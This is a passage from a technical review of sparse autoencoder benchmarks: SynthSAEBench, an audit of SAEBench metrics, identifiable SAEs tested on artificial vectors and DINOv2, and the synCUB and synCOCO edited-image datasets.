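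Chanin (2025) had found a similar result on Gemma-2-2B in the post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. There, too, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but they showed more feature absorption, and classifiers limited to one or 16 of their latents predicted concepts less accurately. Chanin notes that this comparison is not rigorous, as it covers only a few SAEs.

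### A lower bound on difficulty

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a direction by construction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails here is very unlikely to work on a real language model. The benchmark has no nonlinear concepts, which researchers sometimes blame for poor SAE results, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute failures on it to the SAEs and their training.

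The argument works only if the artificial data are at least as easy as real activations in other respects, which nobody can confirm. In a trained network, features that often occur together might have directions that interfere less with each other, whereas SynthSAEBench assigns directions at random. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know what number of features, amount of correlation or hierarchy would be right for a language model.

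Arranging the features in hierarchical trees may also help Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general features before specific ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where features were independent and varied widely in frequency, the Matryoshka SAE was among three types that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, far fewer than TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka SAE still led with a deeper hierarchy, but they do not report a test without any hierarchy.

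Their evidence for realism is that the benchmark reproduces five patterns from language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite weaker reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs show the opposite pattern.
- Classifiers trained with labels detect features better than SAE latents do.
- More active latents raise recall and lower precision.
- JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs perform about equally well.

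These matches make the benchmark more credible, but they are only in direction, not size. They also do not show that the SAEs fail for the same reasons on both kinds of data. For example, a classifier trained with labels would probably beat an unsupervised method on many datasets that look nothing like a language model's activations.

### Testing the tests with known features

The first of these patterns comes from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for language-model SAEs. In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of its eight metrics. These metrics measure recovery only indirectly. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used SynthSAEBench to check three of them:

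- Sparse probing trains a classifier to predict a concept from only k latents. If it succeeds with a small k, the SAE has concentrated the concept in a few latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all professors are men and all nurses are women. Researchers set to zero the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier then recognises the professions in balanced data.
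- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class and removes the N latents that matter most for one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the others.

Other metrics in SAEBench need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

The test used 35 trained SAEs, covering the same five types at seven sparsity levels from 15 to 45 active latents. Chanin added three controls made by damaging a JumpReLU SAE. One had random weights, another had random weights and a threshold that kept about 25 latents active, and the third had its atoms shuffled so they no longer matched their latents. An oracle used the 4,096 most common true directions as atoms and the true strengths as code values, so its MCC and F1 were both 1.

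Chanin then built artificial versions of the tasks, including 92 for sparse probing, such as predicting whether feature 1,347 is active. Some tasks used features outside the 4,096 most common. The SAEs were not expected to learn these features, so a good metric should not reward SAEs for them.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs. A useful metric should have high values in the rows for common features. The three columns use 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 latents for TPP and SCR.

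| Metric | Features in the task | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Common | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing | Common and rarer, combined | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Sparse probing | Rarer | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | Common | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP | Rarer | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | Common | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked feature recovery best, but it could not distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. Probes using 16 latents predicted single common features with more than 99 per cent accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

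TPP with its usual ten latents was unrelated to MCC on common features, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. It correlated better with MCC on the rarer features that should have served as a negative control. SCR with its usual ten latents ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although its correlation of 0.65 looks acceptable. When SCR removed 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.

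Chanin repeated the test on variants of SynthSAEBench with different firing rates or more varied strengths. SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, so the exact values mean little, but a metric that worked well should not have had a correlation near zero.

Experiments on Gemma-2-2B gave further reasons to distrust TPP and SCR. When Chanin evaluated one published SAE five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of TPP was 39 per cent of its average, compared with 4 per cent for SCR and 0.2 per cent for a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. TPP and SCR with 500 latents also fell as SAEs trained for longer. The paper recommends against using either metric.

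The damaged SAEs nevertheless showed a weakness in sparse probing, which examines only the latents, so its score doesn't depend on the atoms. On Gemma-2-2B, a published SAE scored 0.858, and a copy with shuffled atoms scored 0.857. Shuffling reduced SCR from 0.208 to about zero, and TPP also fell sharply. An SAE with a useless dictionary can therefore score well on sparse probing, so a second test that involves the atoms is needed. RAVEL could be that test. It changes one attribute of an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others stay the same. Shuffling the atoms lowered its score from 0.697 to 0.290.

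The audit also weakens part of the evidence for SynthSAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and feature absorption, and close to the best on sparse probing. If TPP and SCR are unreliable, SynthSAEBench's agreement with them is only weak evidence in its favor. The reasoning is also partly circular, because one reason to trust the artificial data is that they agree with SAEBench, yet they are also used to reject parts of it. The noise measurements avoid this problem because they do not depend on SynthSAEBench.

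### Improvements that transfer, and some that may not

A better test of the benchmark is whether changes that improve an SAE on the artificial data also improve it on a real network. For *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026), Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to raise the scores on SynthSAEBench and let it run experiments in a loop. In about two days, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, the level of the classifiers trained with labels, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change, which Claude adapted from a 2010 paper, was an encoder that corrects its first estimate once.

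On language models, this encoder seemed to fail at the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and weaker settings made no clear difference. Chanin suspects Claude partly fitted the SAE to this one synthetic model. Every run of SynthSAEBench uses the same directions, firing rates and trees, so hundreds of small design choices can gradually fit an SAE to them. Testing each improvement on several models with different properties would reduce this risk.

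*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a method called BeFOND. It repeatedly updates its estimate of which features are present instead of using an encoder. Once one feature accounts for part of an activation, the estimates for features with overlapping directions fall. BeFOND also corrects for the smaller training updates that rare features normally receive.

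BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of superposition tested, and its advantage grew as the overlap between features increased. Vafaii and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms, one for each feature. BeFOND again had the highest MCC, as well as the highest F1 both for all features and for the rarest quarter. When the researchers removed the interaction between overlapping features, recovery got worse as the overlap increased.

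Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested from the Matching Pursuit results that more expressive encoders easily overfit. BeFOND's procedure is also more expressive than an ordinary encoder but improves recovery, so greater expressiveness does not always hurt recovery. One likely reason is that BeFOND can lower its estimate for a feature when another explains the input better, while Matching Pursuit fits each new atom to the part of the input that earlier atoms left unexplained.

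The improvement carried over to Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND predicted concepts from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.789, against 0.774 for the Matryoshka SAE. Chanin estimates that differences above 0.004 on this test exceed the evaluation noise. On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827 and BatchTopK scored 0.748. These results cover one method on one layer of one model, but they show that a gain on SynthSAEBench can also appear in a real language model.

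All these checks used language models. No published study appears to have compared SynthSAEBench results with SAEs trained on a vision model. Klotz and colleagues name the collage benchmark as the way to test vision SAEs against known factors. SynthSAEBench's vectors happen to have as many dimensions as DINOv2's activations, but their length and degree of superposition are based on those of language models. The firing rates may also be wrong for vision, since neighbouring patches of an image often show the same object or background.

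Researchers could directly test whether SynthSAEBench rankings apply to vision models by training the same five types of SAE on DINOv2 activations and comparing their latents with labelled concepts. If the Matryoshka SAE's latents matched the concepts best and Matching Pursuit's matched them worst despite better reconstruction, researchers would have some reason to use the rankings for vision models.

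## Identifiable SAEs: the same models on artificial vectors and on DINOv2

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello trained four types of SAE on their own artificial vectors and on the patch activations of DINOv2, a vision model. SynthSAEBench still lacks such a comparison. Both kinds of vector have 768 dimensions, and every SAE has 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active per input. They also used a layer of the language model Pythia-160m.

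An identifiable SAE, or iSAE, is meant to learn nearly the same dictionary and codes in every training run. The full version came very close to this on artificial vectors. On DINOv2, however, the full version's runs agreed with one another less than those of an ordinary TopK SAE did.

### Two codes for one activation

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) distinguishes the problem of finding an activation's sparse code when the dictionary is known from the problem of finding the dictionary itself. The impossibility result of Nelson and colleagues concerns the first problem and, unlike the 2019 theorem, holds even when the dictionary is fixed.

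Their proof relies on four atoms in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (4, 5) is 4 times the first atom plus 5 times the second, but also 2.24 times the third plus 4.47 times the fourth. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the activation exactly (up to rounding), so reconstruction error and sparsity cannot be used to choose between them. For any continuous encoder that uses such a dictionary, there is a second encoder with the same reconstructions but different active atoms on some inputs.

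The theorem applies to a specially constructed dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, it could reconstruct only 40 of DINOv2's 768 dimensions. A trained SAE is unlikely to have such a dictionary. According to the abstract, the theory shows that different runs are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes, but the proof shows only that different codes are possible.

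### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property, introduced earlier as a condition for stable codes, rules out such arrangements of atoms. It requires the squared length of Dz to stay between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z, for every code z with at most a given number of non-zero entries. For two atoms of length 1, the smallest δ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity. The third and fourth atoms in the example have a δ of 0.8. For all four together, δ is at least 1, because some combinations of them sum to zero.

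The property makes codes unique when δ is below 1. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, so if the property holds for 2k entries, (1 − δ)‖z − z′‖² cannot exceed zero. Since δ is below 1, the two codes must be equal.

Because 4,096 atoms have more than 10⁹⁶ subsets of 40, the approximate version that Nelson and colleagues use covers only sets of atoms that are active in at least one of two observed inputs. Any two atoms in use still appear together in one of these sets, so no two of them can be almost parallel. The approximate version is weaker because it ignores larger combinations that never occur.

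To estimate how well a dictionary meets the condition, they take the 80 atoms with the largest encoder values for an input, twice the number that will be active. For this set S, their measure is equivalent to

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)²

where dᵢ and dⱼ are atoms of length 1. R is zero if all the atoms are perpendicular. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, its expected value is 79/768, or about 0.10.

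### The near-identifiability theorem

Under the conditions already described, the main theorem guarantees that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes. Its proof treats the span of each set of k active atoms as a flat patch of activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct the inputs accurately, and the inputs on one of the first SAE's patches vary enough, the second SAE must have a patch in almost the same position.

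The proof then matches individual atoms. Two patches that share one atom meet along its direction, as two planes meet in a line. The corresponding patches in the second SAE must also share exactly one atom, and the proof pairs it with the first. Once the atoms match, the codes must nearly match too, and the remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that one assumption was too weak to ensure that the varied inputs on a patch of the first SAE also share a patch in the second, as the proof requires. They now require the code values on each patch to fill a region of positive volume. They have verified the explicit error bounds in Lean, but have not formalised the step from this new assumption to the conditions used there.

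The theorem requires very accurate reconstruction. With 40 active atoms, the published bound allows an error of at most about 0.7 per cent of the length of the longest activation, even if all the atoms are perpendicular. The training recipe scales activations to length 1, so the lowest mean squared error on DINOv2, 0.191, corresponds to an error of about 44 per cent of that length. Even the lowest error on artificial vectors, 0.001, corresponds to about 3 per cent, so the theorem does not cover any of the trained SAEs. It suggests why a better-conditioned dictionary might help, but it cannot be used to predict results on DINOv2.

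### Three changes to the TopK SAE

The first change allows negative code values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposed keeping the k values with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. One atom can then represent two opposites. In the paper's example, an atom has a positive value for "man" and a negative value for "woman", whereas a TopK SAE would need two atoms.

The second change adds the penalty R(S) to the training loss, with a weight of 0.1. The penalty pushes apart atoms that are likely to be active on the same input. An SAE with signed codes and this penalty is an iSAE.

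The third change replaces the usual encoder with one that revises its code over five steps. Each step computes

z⁽ᵗ⁾ = AbsTopK(Vz⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + W(x − b))

where x is the activation, b is a learned offset, and V and W are learned matrices. The code starts at zero. Zhu and colleagues show that the usual SAE encoder resembles a single step of an iterative method for sparse coding. In that method, V would be I − DᵀD, which corrects each atom's reading for what the other active atoms already explain. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the trade-off: sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, while an SAE encoder saves time by computing the code in a single pass but loses some precision. Nelson and colleagues call the version with all three changes iSAE-ME, for multi-step encoding.

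### Opposite results on artificial and real activations

The artificial vectors are weighted sums of 4,096 true directions, without noise. To get the weights for each vector, the generator draws 4,096 Gaussian numbers and sets all but the 40 largest in magnitude to zero. In the i.i.d. data, the directions are independent and random. In the mixture data, they form clusters, so some are similar to one another.

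Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type with different random seeds. Unlike the archetypal SAEs, these did not all start from the same dictionary. They matched the atoms of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, then divided the number of atoms active in both runs by the number active in at least one. The table shows this overlap and the mean squared reconstruction error.

| SAE | i.i.d.: error | i.i.d.: overlap | Mixture: error | Mixture: overlap | DINOv2: error | DINOv2: overlap |
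|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.217 | 0.519 |
| AbsTopK (signed codes) | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.235 | 0.524 |
| iSAE (signed codes and penalty) | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.237 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME (all three changes) | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.191 | 0.356 |

On the i.i.d. data, two TopK runs shared about 8 of their 40 active atoms, while two iSAE-ME runs shared nearly all 40. On DINOv2, two TopK runs shared about 27 atoms and two iSAE-ME runs shared about 21, although iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error. Runs of the iSAE without the multi-step encoder shared the most atoms, about 30.

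According to the abstract, the changes lower reconstruction error and improve stability. On DINOv2, each version of the iSAE improved on TopK in only one of these respects. The iSAE had a higher overlap but a larger error, and iSAE-ME had a smaller error but a lower overlap.

The rankings also differed between the two real networks. On Pythia-160m, signed codes alone had the highest overlap, at 0.631, compared with 0.398 for TopK. Adding the penalty lowered it to 0.526, and then adding the multi-step encoder lowered it to 0.375. Nelson and colleagues report these values without margins of error, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences are meaningful.

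Overlap counts a barely active atom as much as a strongly active one. The distance between matched codes, relative to the codes' average length, gives larger values more weight. On DINOv2, this distance was almost the same for TopK (0.442) and iSAE-ME (0.451), so the extra disagreement about active atoms may mostly involve small code values. The iSAE still did better than both, at 0.372. On Pythia, iSAE-ME had a much smaller distance than TopK (0.297 against 0.492), despite its slightly lower overlap.

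### Signed codes fit the generator

The generator gives the signed variants an advantage. Half of all active features in the artificial data have negative values, and a TopK SAE needs separate atoms for a feature's positive and negative values. It would need 8,192 atoms to represent all 4,096 features, but it has only 4,096. That is exactly enough for an AbsTopK SAE, which can represent both signs with one atom.

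This mismatch could explain most of TopK's poor result, judging by a rough calculation that is not in the paper. If each run learned a random half of the 8,192 signed directions, it would miss about half of the variance. Two runs would share about 10 of 40 active atoms, and their dictionaries would have an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.65. The measured values are an error of 0.447, about 8 shared atoms and a similarity of 0.606.

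The low starting point of 0.113 is therefore weak evidence that TopK SAEs are unstable in general. Training a TopK SAE with 8,192 atoms on the same data would be a fairer comparison, as would using a generator with non-negative codes, like that of SynthSAEBench.

Signed codes reduced the error by 29 per cent on the i.i.d. data and by 15 per cent on the mixture data, although the paper's text gives a range of 30 to 40 per cent. They increased it by 8 per cent on DINOv2 and from 0.166 to 0.177 on Pythia-160m. But Zhu and colleagues had found that AbsTopK, which uses signed codes, usually reconstructed activations better than TopK on four other language models. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the disagreement.

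Another possible reason is that many concepts in DINOv2 are present or absent and have no opposite. A negative reading may then reflect only overlap between directions. In the earlier example with three directions 120 degrees apart, an input with only the first feature active gave the readings 1, −½ and −½. TopK discards the negative readings, but AbsTopK with k = 2 would keep one of them and report a feature that is absent. Inspecting the atoms that often take negative values on DINOv2 would show whether they represent real opposites.

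### Why the multi-step encoder makes runs disagree

On the i.i.d. data, the SAE's own encoder was clearly the weak point. The AbsTopK dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935, but using that encoder gave an overlap of only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues instead applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914. This multi-step sparse coding method refits all the chosen weights each time it adds an atom.

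A five-step encoder reconstructed almost perfectly with 40 features active at once. This result also qualifies Cui and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion about recovery at realistic levels of sparsity, since their theory covers only a simple encoder.

On DINOv2, replacing the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit lowered the overlap for all four types of SAE, from 0.585 to 0.386 for the iSAE. The usual encoder therefore did not limit agreement on DINOv2 the way it had on the artificial vectors.

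Nelson and colleagues attribute iSAE-ME's disagreement on real activations mainly to optimisation. The encoder is expressive enough to reconstruct well, so they think the problem is that training reaches different solutions in different runs. They also acknowledge that the SAEs may be too small for the data.

However, runs can reach different solutions even if training has not failed. The artificial data have an exact solution with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features, and the SAEs use these same numbers. DINOv2 may have no such solution, in which case many dictionaries could fit about equally well, and a more flexible encoder might make more of them usable. A better optimiser would not then make the runs agree. Comparing the reconstruction errors of individual runs would help distinguish the two explanations. If training sometimes gets stuck, some runs should have clearly lower errors than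 others. If all runs have similar errors but different dictionaries, the data probably do not single out one solution.

Even on simple artificial data, SAEs can agree less between runs when the dictionary size doesn't match the number of features. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 80 atoms on data with 800 features, and the average cosine similarity between runs was only 0.60. Testing iSAE-ME on SynthSAEBench, which also has more features than atoms, would show whether the method's advantage depends on a dictionary of the right size.

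The number of active atoms and the length of training may matter too. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable across runs at k = 64 and 56 per cent at k = 128, but almost none were at k = 256. At the two lower values of k, stability generally increased with training. The iSAE results on real activations cover only k = 40, so they do not show whether the same version would do best at other values.

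Multi-step encoding can still have benefits that agreement does not measure. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al.) found that relying less on a one-pass encoder reduced several faults in SAEs. BeFOND, which also revises its codes repeatedly, predicted concepts on Gemma-2-2B better than other SAEs. But iSAE-ME did not improve concept prediction on Pythia-160m. All four of Nelson and colleagues' SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing, although their overlaps ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. There was no comparable test on DINOv2.

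### Agreement without a check against the truth

In an earlier paper, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues distinguish statistical identifiability, where training runs agree, from structural identifiability, where those runs recover the factors behind the data. Their theory connects the two only if reconstruction is perfect and further assumptions hold about how the factors produce the data. The identifiability scores in the iSAE study all measure agreement between runs.

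The researchers knew the true dictionary for the artificial data and could have compared the learned dictionaries with it. The comparison would probably have confirmed that iSAE-ME recovered the true dictionary on the i.i.d. data, since a wrong dictionary could hardly reconstruct noiseless data so accurately with only 40 atoms per input. It remains uncertain whether the other SAEs recovered it.

The mixture data show why the missing comparison matters. The penalty reduced R from 0.229 for AbsTopK to 0.095 for the iSAE, slightly below the value expected for random directions. But the true directions form clusters, so they should overlap more than random ones. The iSAE-ME, which used the same penalty but reconstructed the data much better, had an R of 0.230. The iSAE may therefore have learned atoms too close to perpendicular to match the true directions, even though its runs agreed with each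 other more than AbsTopK's did. This evidence is indirect because R also depends on which atoms the encoder selects.

The same could have happened on DINOv2, where the penalty lowered R from 0.159 to 0.130 and raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585. Pushing atoms toward being perpendicular can make runs agree whether or not DINOv2 stores its concepts in perpendicular directions, just as PCA returns the same perpendicular axes every time. The higher overlap is therefore not evidence that the iSAE found DINOv2's concepts more accurately.

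Agreement between runs can also underestimate how well SAEs recover the true features. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 atoms for 80 features, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 with the true directions but only 0.77 between runs. Several atoms could match the same feature, and different runs learned different extra atoms. If 4,096 atoms are more than necessary to represent DINOv2's activations, some of the disagreement between runs could be harmless.

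One-to-one matching can also miss larger structures that runs share. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that atoms that differed between runs could together span nearly the same subspace. In artificial data with planted features that each occupied several dimensions, SAEs recovered the subspaces but not the individual features. If hue occupies a plane in DINOv2, for example, two runs might find the same plane but divide it into different atoms. The overlap score would count this as disagreement even if the colour information were the same.

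### Artificial images with dependent patches

The artificial vectors also lack the spatial structure of images. In DINOv2, neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) found that a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

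An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches of an image does not change its loss. The loss therefore does not favour an atom that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered parts. The spatial SAE proposed by Mencattini and colleagues splits each code into one part that should be similar in neighbouring patches and another that captures local details such as edges. Both parts use the same dictionary.

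They tested it on artificial images where most features extend over regions and others are local. Recovery of the known concepts improved in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the atoms matched concepts better and covered more coherent regions for all four types of SAE tested, although reconstruction got worse, mainly in fine spatial detail.

As with signed codes, the generator follows the new method's assumptions, so the method's success on the artificial data is not surprising. But Mencattini and colleagues had also measured the spatial dependence in DINOv2, and the improvement in concepts carried over to that model. Nelson and colleagues did not report a similar check of whether DINOv2's features take positive and negative values equally often.

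## synCUB and synCOCO: image pairs that differ in one attribute

Nelson and colleagues could only compare their DINOv2 dictionaries with one another. Klotz and colleagues instead use concepts that people have labelled in photographs. They first find the SAE latents that best match each label, then change one labelled attribute in an image and check whether the matching latents switch on or off.

### Why matching labels is not enough

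The photographs come from CUB and COCO. CUB is the bird collection on which Leemann and colleagues tried DMA, and it has labels for 312 attributes. COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, with labels for 80 types of object.

Attributes in CUB are closely tied to species, so a latent that fires for Blue Jays will match the label "blue crown" even if it responds to the bird's shape or surroundings. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem in concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first predict a list of labelled concepts and then use those predictions to choose a class. The test used 38,400 generated images of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. The best of these models predicted the labels of ordinary CUB photographs with about 97 per cent accuracy, but none detected more than 45.7 per cent of the substituted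 attributes, compared with 94 per cent for people.

SAE latents matched to CUB labels could fail in the same way. Klotz and colleagues could not use SUB to test this directly, because it does not show the same bird before and after a change. They made their own image pairs instead, starting from SUB's 33 species and 45 attributes.

### Making and checking the pairs

To make synCUB, Klotz and colleagues gave the image editor FLUX.2 a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute, such as a spotted breast. They instructed it to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background. For synCOCO, they used the editor to remove all objects of one type from a scene. They did not add objects, because the results would often look implausible.

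| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Replace one attribute of a bird | Remove one type of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or object types edited | 43 | 79 |

To find bad edits, the researchers trained a classifier on the original labels and flagged every pair in which it misclassified the edited attribute in either image. They flagged 54 per cent of the synCUB pairs and 72 per cent of the synCOCO pairs. The classifier was unreliable, with an average F1 per attribute of 0.28 on the synthetic bird images, so the researchers reviewed flagged pairs by eye.

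For synCUB, Klotz and colleagues reviewed only the flagged pairs and removed 130 of them. They later mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs and judged them without knowing which were which. They rejected 20.7 per cent of the flagged pairs and 10.7 per cent of the unflagged, and therefore estimate the remaining error rate at roughly 10 per cent. It may be higher, since the original review removed only about 8 per cent of the flagged pairs and the blind review was evidently stricter.

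A person approved every pair in the final synCOCO dataset. Reviewers rejected 36 per cent of the pairs that had passed the classifier check, mostly because part of the object was still visible.

Reviewers also looked for unintended changes, but they could easily miss a slight shift in lighting or texture that alters the activations. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which also uses FLUX.2, describes an additional check in which a segmentation model marks the region that should change, and a pair passes only if the pixels change enough inside that region and very little outside it. It would also be useful to have the editor reproduce a photograph without changing any attribute and count how many latents still switch.

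### Matching latents to labels

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on a small version of DINOv2 and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They used one vector summarising each image instead of one vector per patch. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents. All except JumpReLU were limited to 32 active latents per image, though for some variants this limit applied to the average over a batch.

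The simplest way to match is to pick the latent with the highest F1 for each attribute, counting any value above zero as active. This works poorly if the SAE has split an attribute across several latents. The researchers therefore propose fully-binary matching pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small group of latents for each attribute:

1. Pick the latent that best predicts which images have the attribute.
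2. Set aside the images on which that latent fires.
3. Pick the latent that best predicts the remaining images with the attribute.
4. Repeat until the group has three latents or another latent would no longer raise its F1.

The group counts as active if any of its latents fires. Two latents that each fire on a different half of an attribute's images therefore have an F1 of 1 as a group.

Further latents can add missing images to a group, but they cannot undo false alarms. FBMP therefore works best when it favours precision in choosing each latent. Klotz and colleagues do this with a weighted version of F1,

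F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

and recommend β = 0.5. Suppose one latent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9, and another has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. Ordinary F1 prefers the first latent (0.64 against 0.57), while F₀.₅ prefers the second (0.77 against 0.55).

FBMP gave better matches than single latents for all four types of SAE. In one TopK SAE, with groups limited to 20 latents, half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models with concepts such as sentiment and tense. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features.

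Even the best groups matched the labels much less well than supervised linear classifiers trained on the same vectors did. The SAEs therefore isolated only part of the attribute information in the vectors.

Errors in the labels also limit the scores. Bader and colleagues found that, for species that are supposed to have a given attribute, only 57.5 per cent of individual photographs were labelled as having it. A latent that fired on every photograph of those species would have a precision of at most 0.575 and an F1 of at most 0.73. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a bird's breast or crown is not visible in every photograph.

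### When a response counts as correct

After the edit, the latents for the new attribute should switch on and those for the old one should switch off. For each pair, δ_add is 1 if the group for the new attribute becomes active, −1 if it stops being active and 0 if nothing changes. δ_rem is the same quantity for the old attribute. Averaging both over all pairs gives the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score:

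TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted. If the "spotted" group switches on and the "solid" group switches off, the pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2. If the "spotted" group was already active before the edit and the "solid" group still switches off, δ_add is 0 and the pair contributes 0 − (−1) = 1. On synCOCO, where nothing is added, the researchers set Δ_add to zero, so a perfect score is 1, compared with 2 on synCUB.

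The score depends only on whether a latent is zero or nonzero. A latent that falls from 5 to 0.1 counts as unchanged, while one that falls from 0.1 to 0 counts as a full response.

Klotz and colleagues calculate Δstay to check whether other latents change, which TAPAScore does not measure. Δstay is the share of cases in which the group for an unedited attribute switches on or off. With FBMP, it averaged 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB, which they describe as low.

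However, 0.21 is not negligible. If it applied to all 310 unedited CUB attributes, about 65 groups would switch in a typical pair. Far fewer latents could switch, because several attributes can share a latent. For example, one latent for yellow could belong to the groups for yellow head, crown and throat.

In TopK SAEs, drift could also occur when a latent that becomes stronger pushes an unrelated one out of the top 32. This is probably not the main cause, because JumpReLU SAEs have no such limit and their Δstay on synCUB was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for TopK. Δstay covers only latents that match some attribute, so it does not measure how the rest of the dictionary reacts.

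### Good matches that fail the edit test

Klotz and colleagues first tested whether the scores distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. TAPAScore fell to nearly zero for both, and the matching scores also fell clearly. An existing score, which measures the similarity among images that activate a latent, barely changed.

The matching score and TAPAScore were often best at different dictionary sizes. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for CUB, the matching score improved up to 2,048 latents, but TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For COCO, the matching score improved until about 512–1,024 latents and then levelled off, while TAPAScore fell at larger sizes for most types of SAE.

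The researchers also compared the two scores across all combinations of SAE type and dictionary size. On synCUB, combinations with better matches tended to respond better to edits. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero with FBMP and negative with single latents. The study reports averages over image pairs, so it does not show what share of label-matched latents failed the edit test.

A latent can match a label without representing what the label names. The latent that best matched "sports ball" in a TopK SAE fired most strongly on four tennis pictures, one of which had no visible ball. If this latent represents tennis in general, it should stay active when the editor removes the ball from a tennis scene.

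Klotz and colleagues conclude that medium-sized dictionaries offer the best trade-off. The evidence for birds has limited generality because CUB is a small dataset and the SAEs were trained on only one vector per photograph. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, reconstruction error on test images rose as the dictionary grew, which suggests overfitting. A larger training set might therefore support a larger dictionary. Overfitting does not explain the COCO result, because larger dictionaries always reconstructed the COCO test images better.

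The results also depended on the vision model. With DINOv2, TAPAScore generally fell less at large dictionary sizes, and Matryoshka SAEs on synCUB had their highest TAPAScores with the largest dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs did best on SynthSAEBench, but on synCOCO with CLIP they had lower TAPAScores than the other types.

### What edited photographs add, and what remains unknown

Edited photographs look more natural than collages. They also separate attributes that normally occur together, because an edit can change the colour of a bird's crown while the species stays the same. Träuble and colleagues used such pairs for training, whereas Klotz and colleagues use them only for testing.

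However, the test cannot evaluate latents that match no label, or show how many of the model's concepts an SAE has missed.

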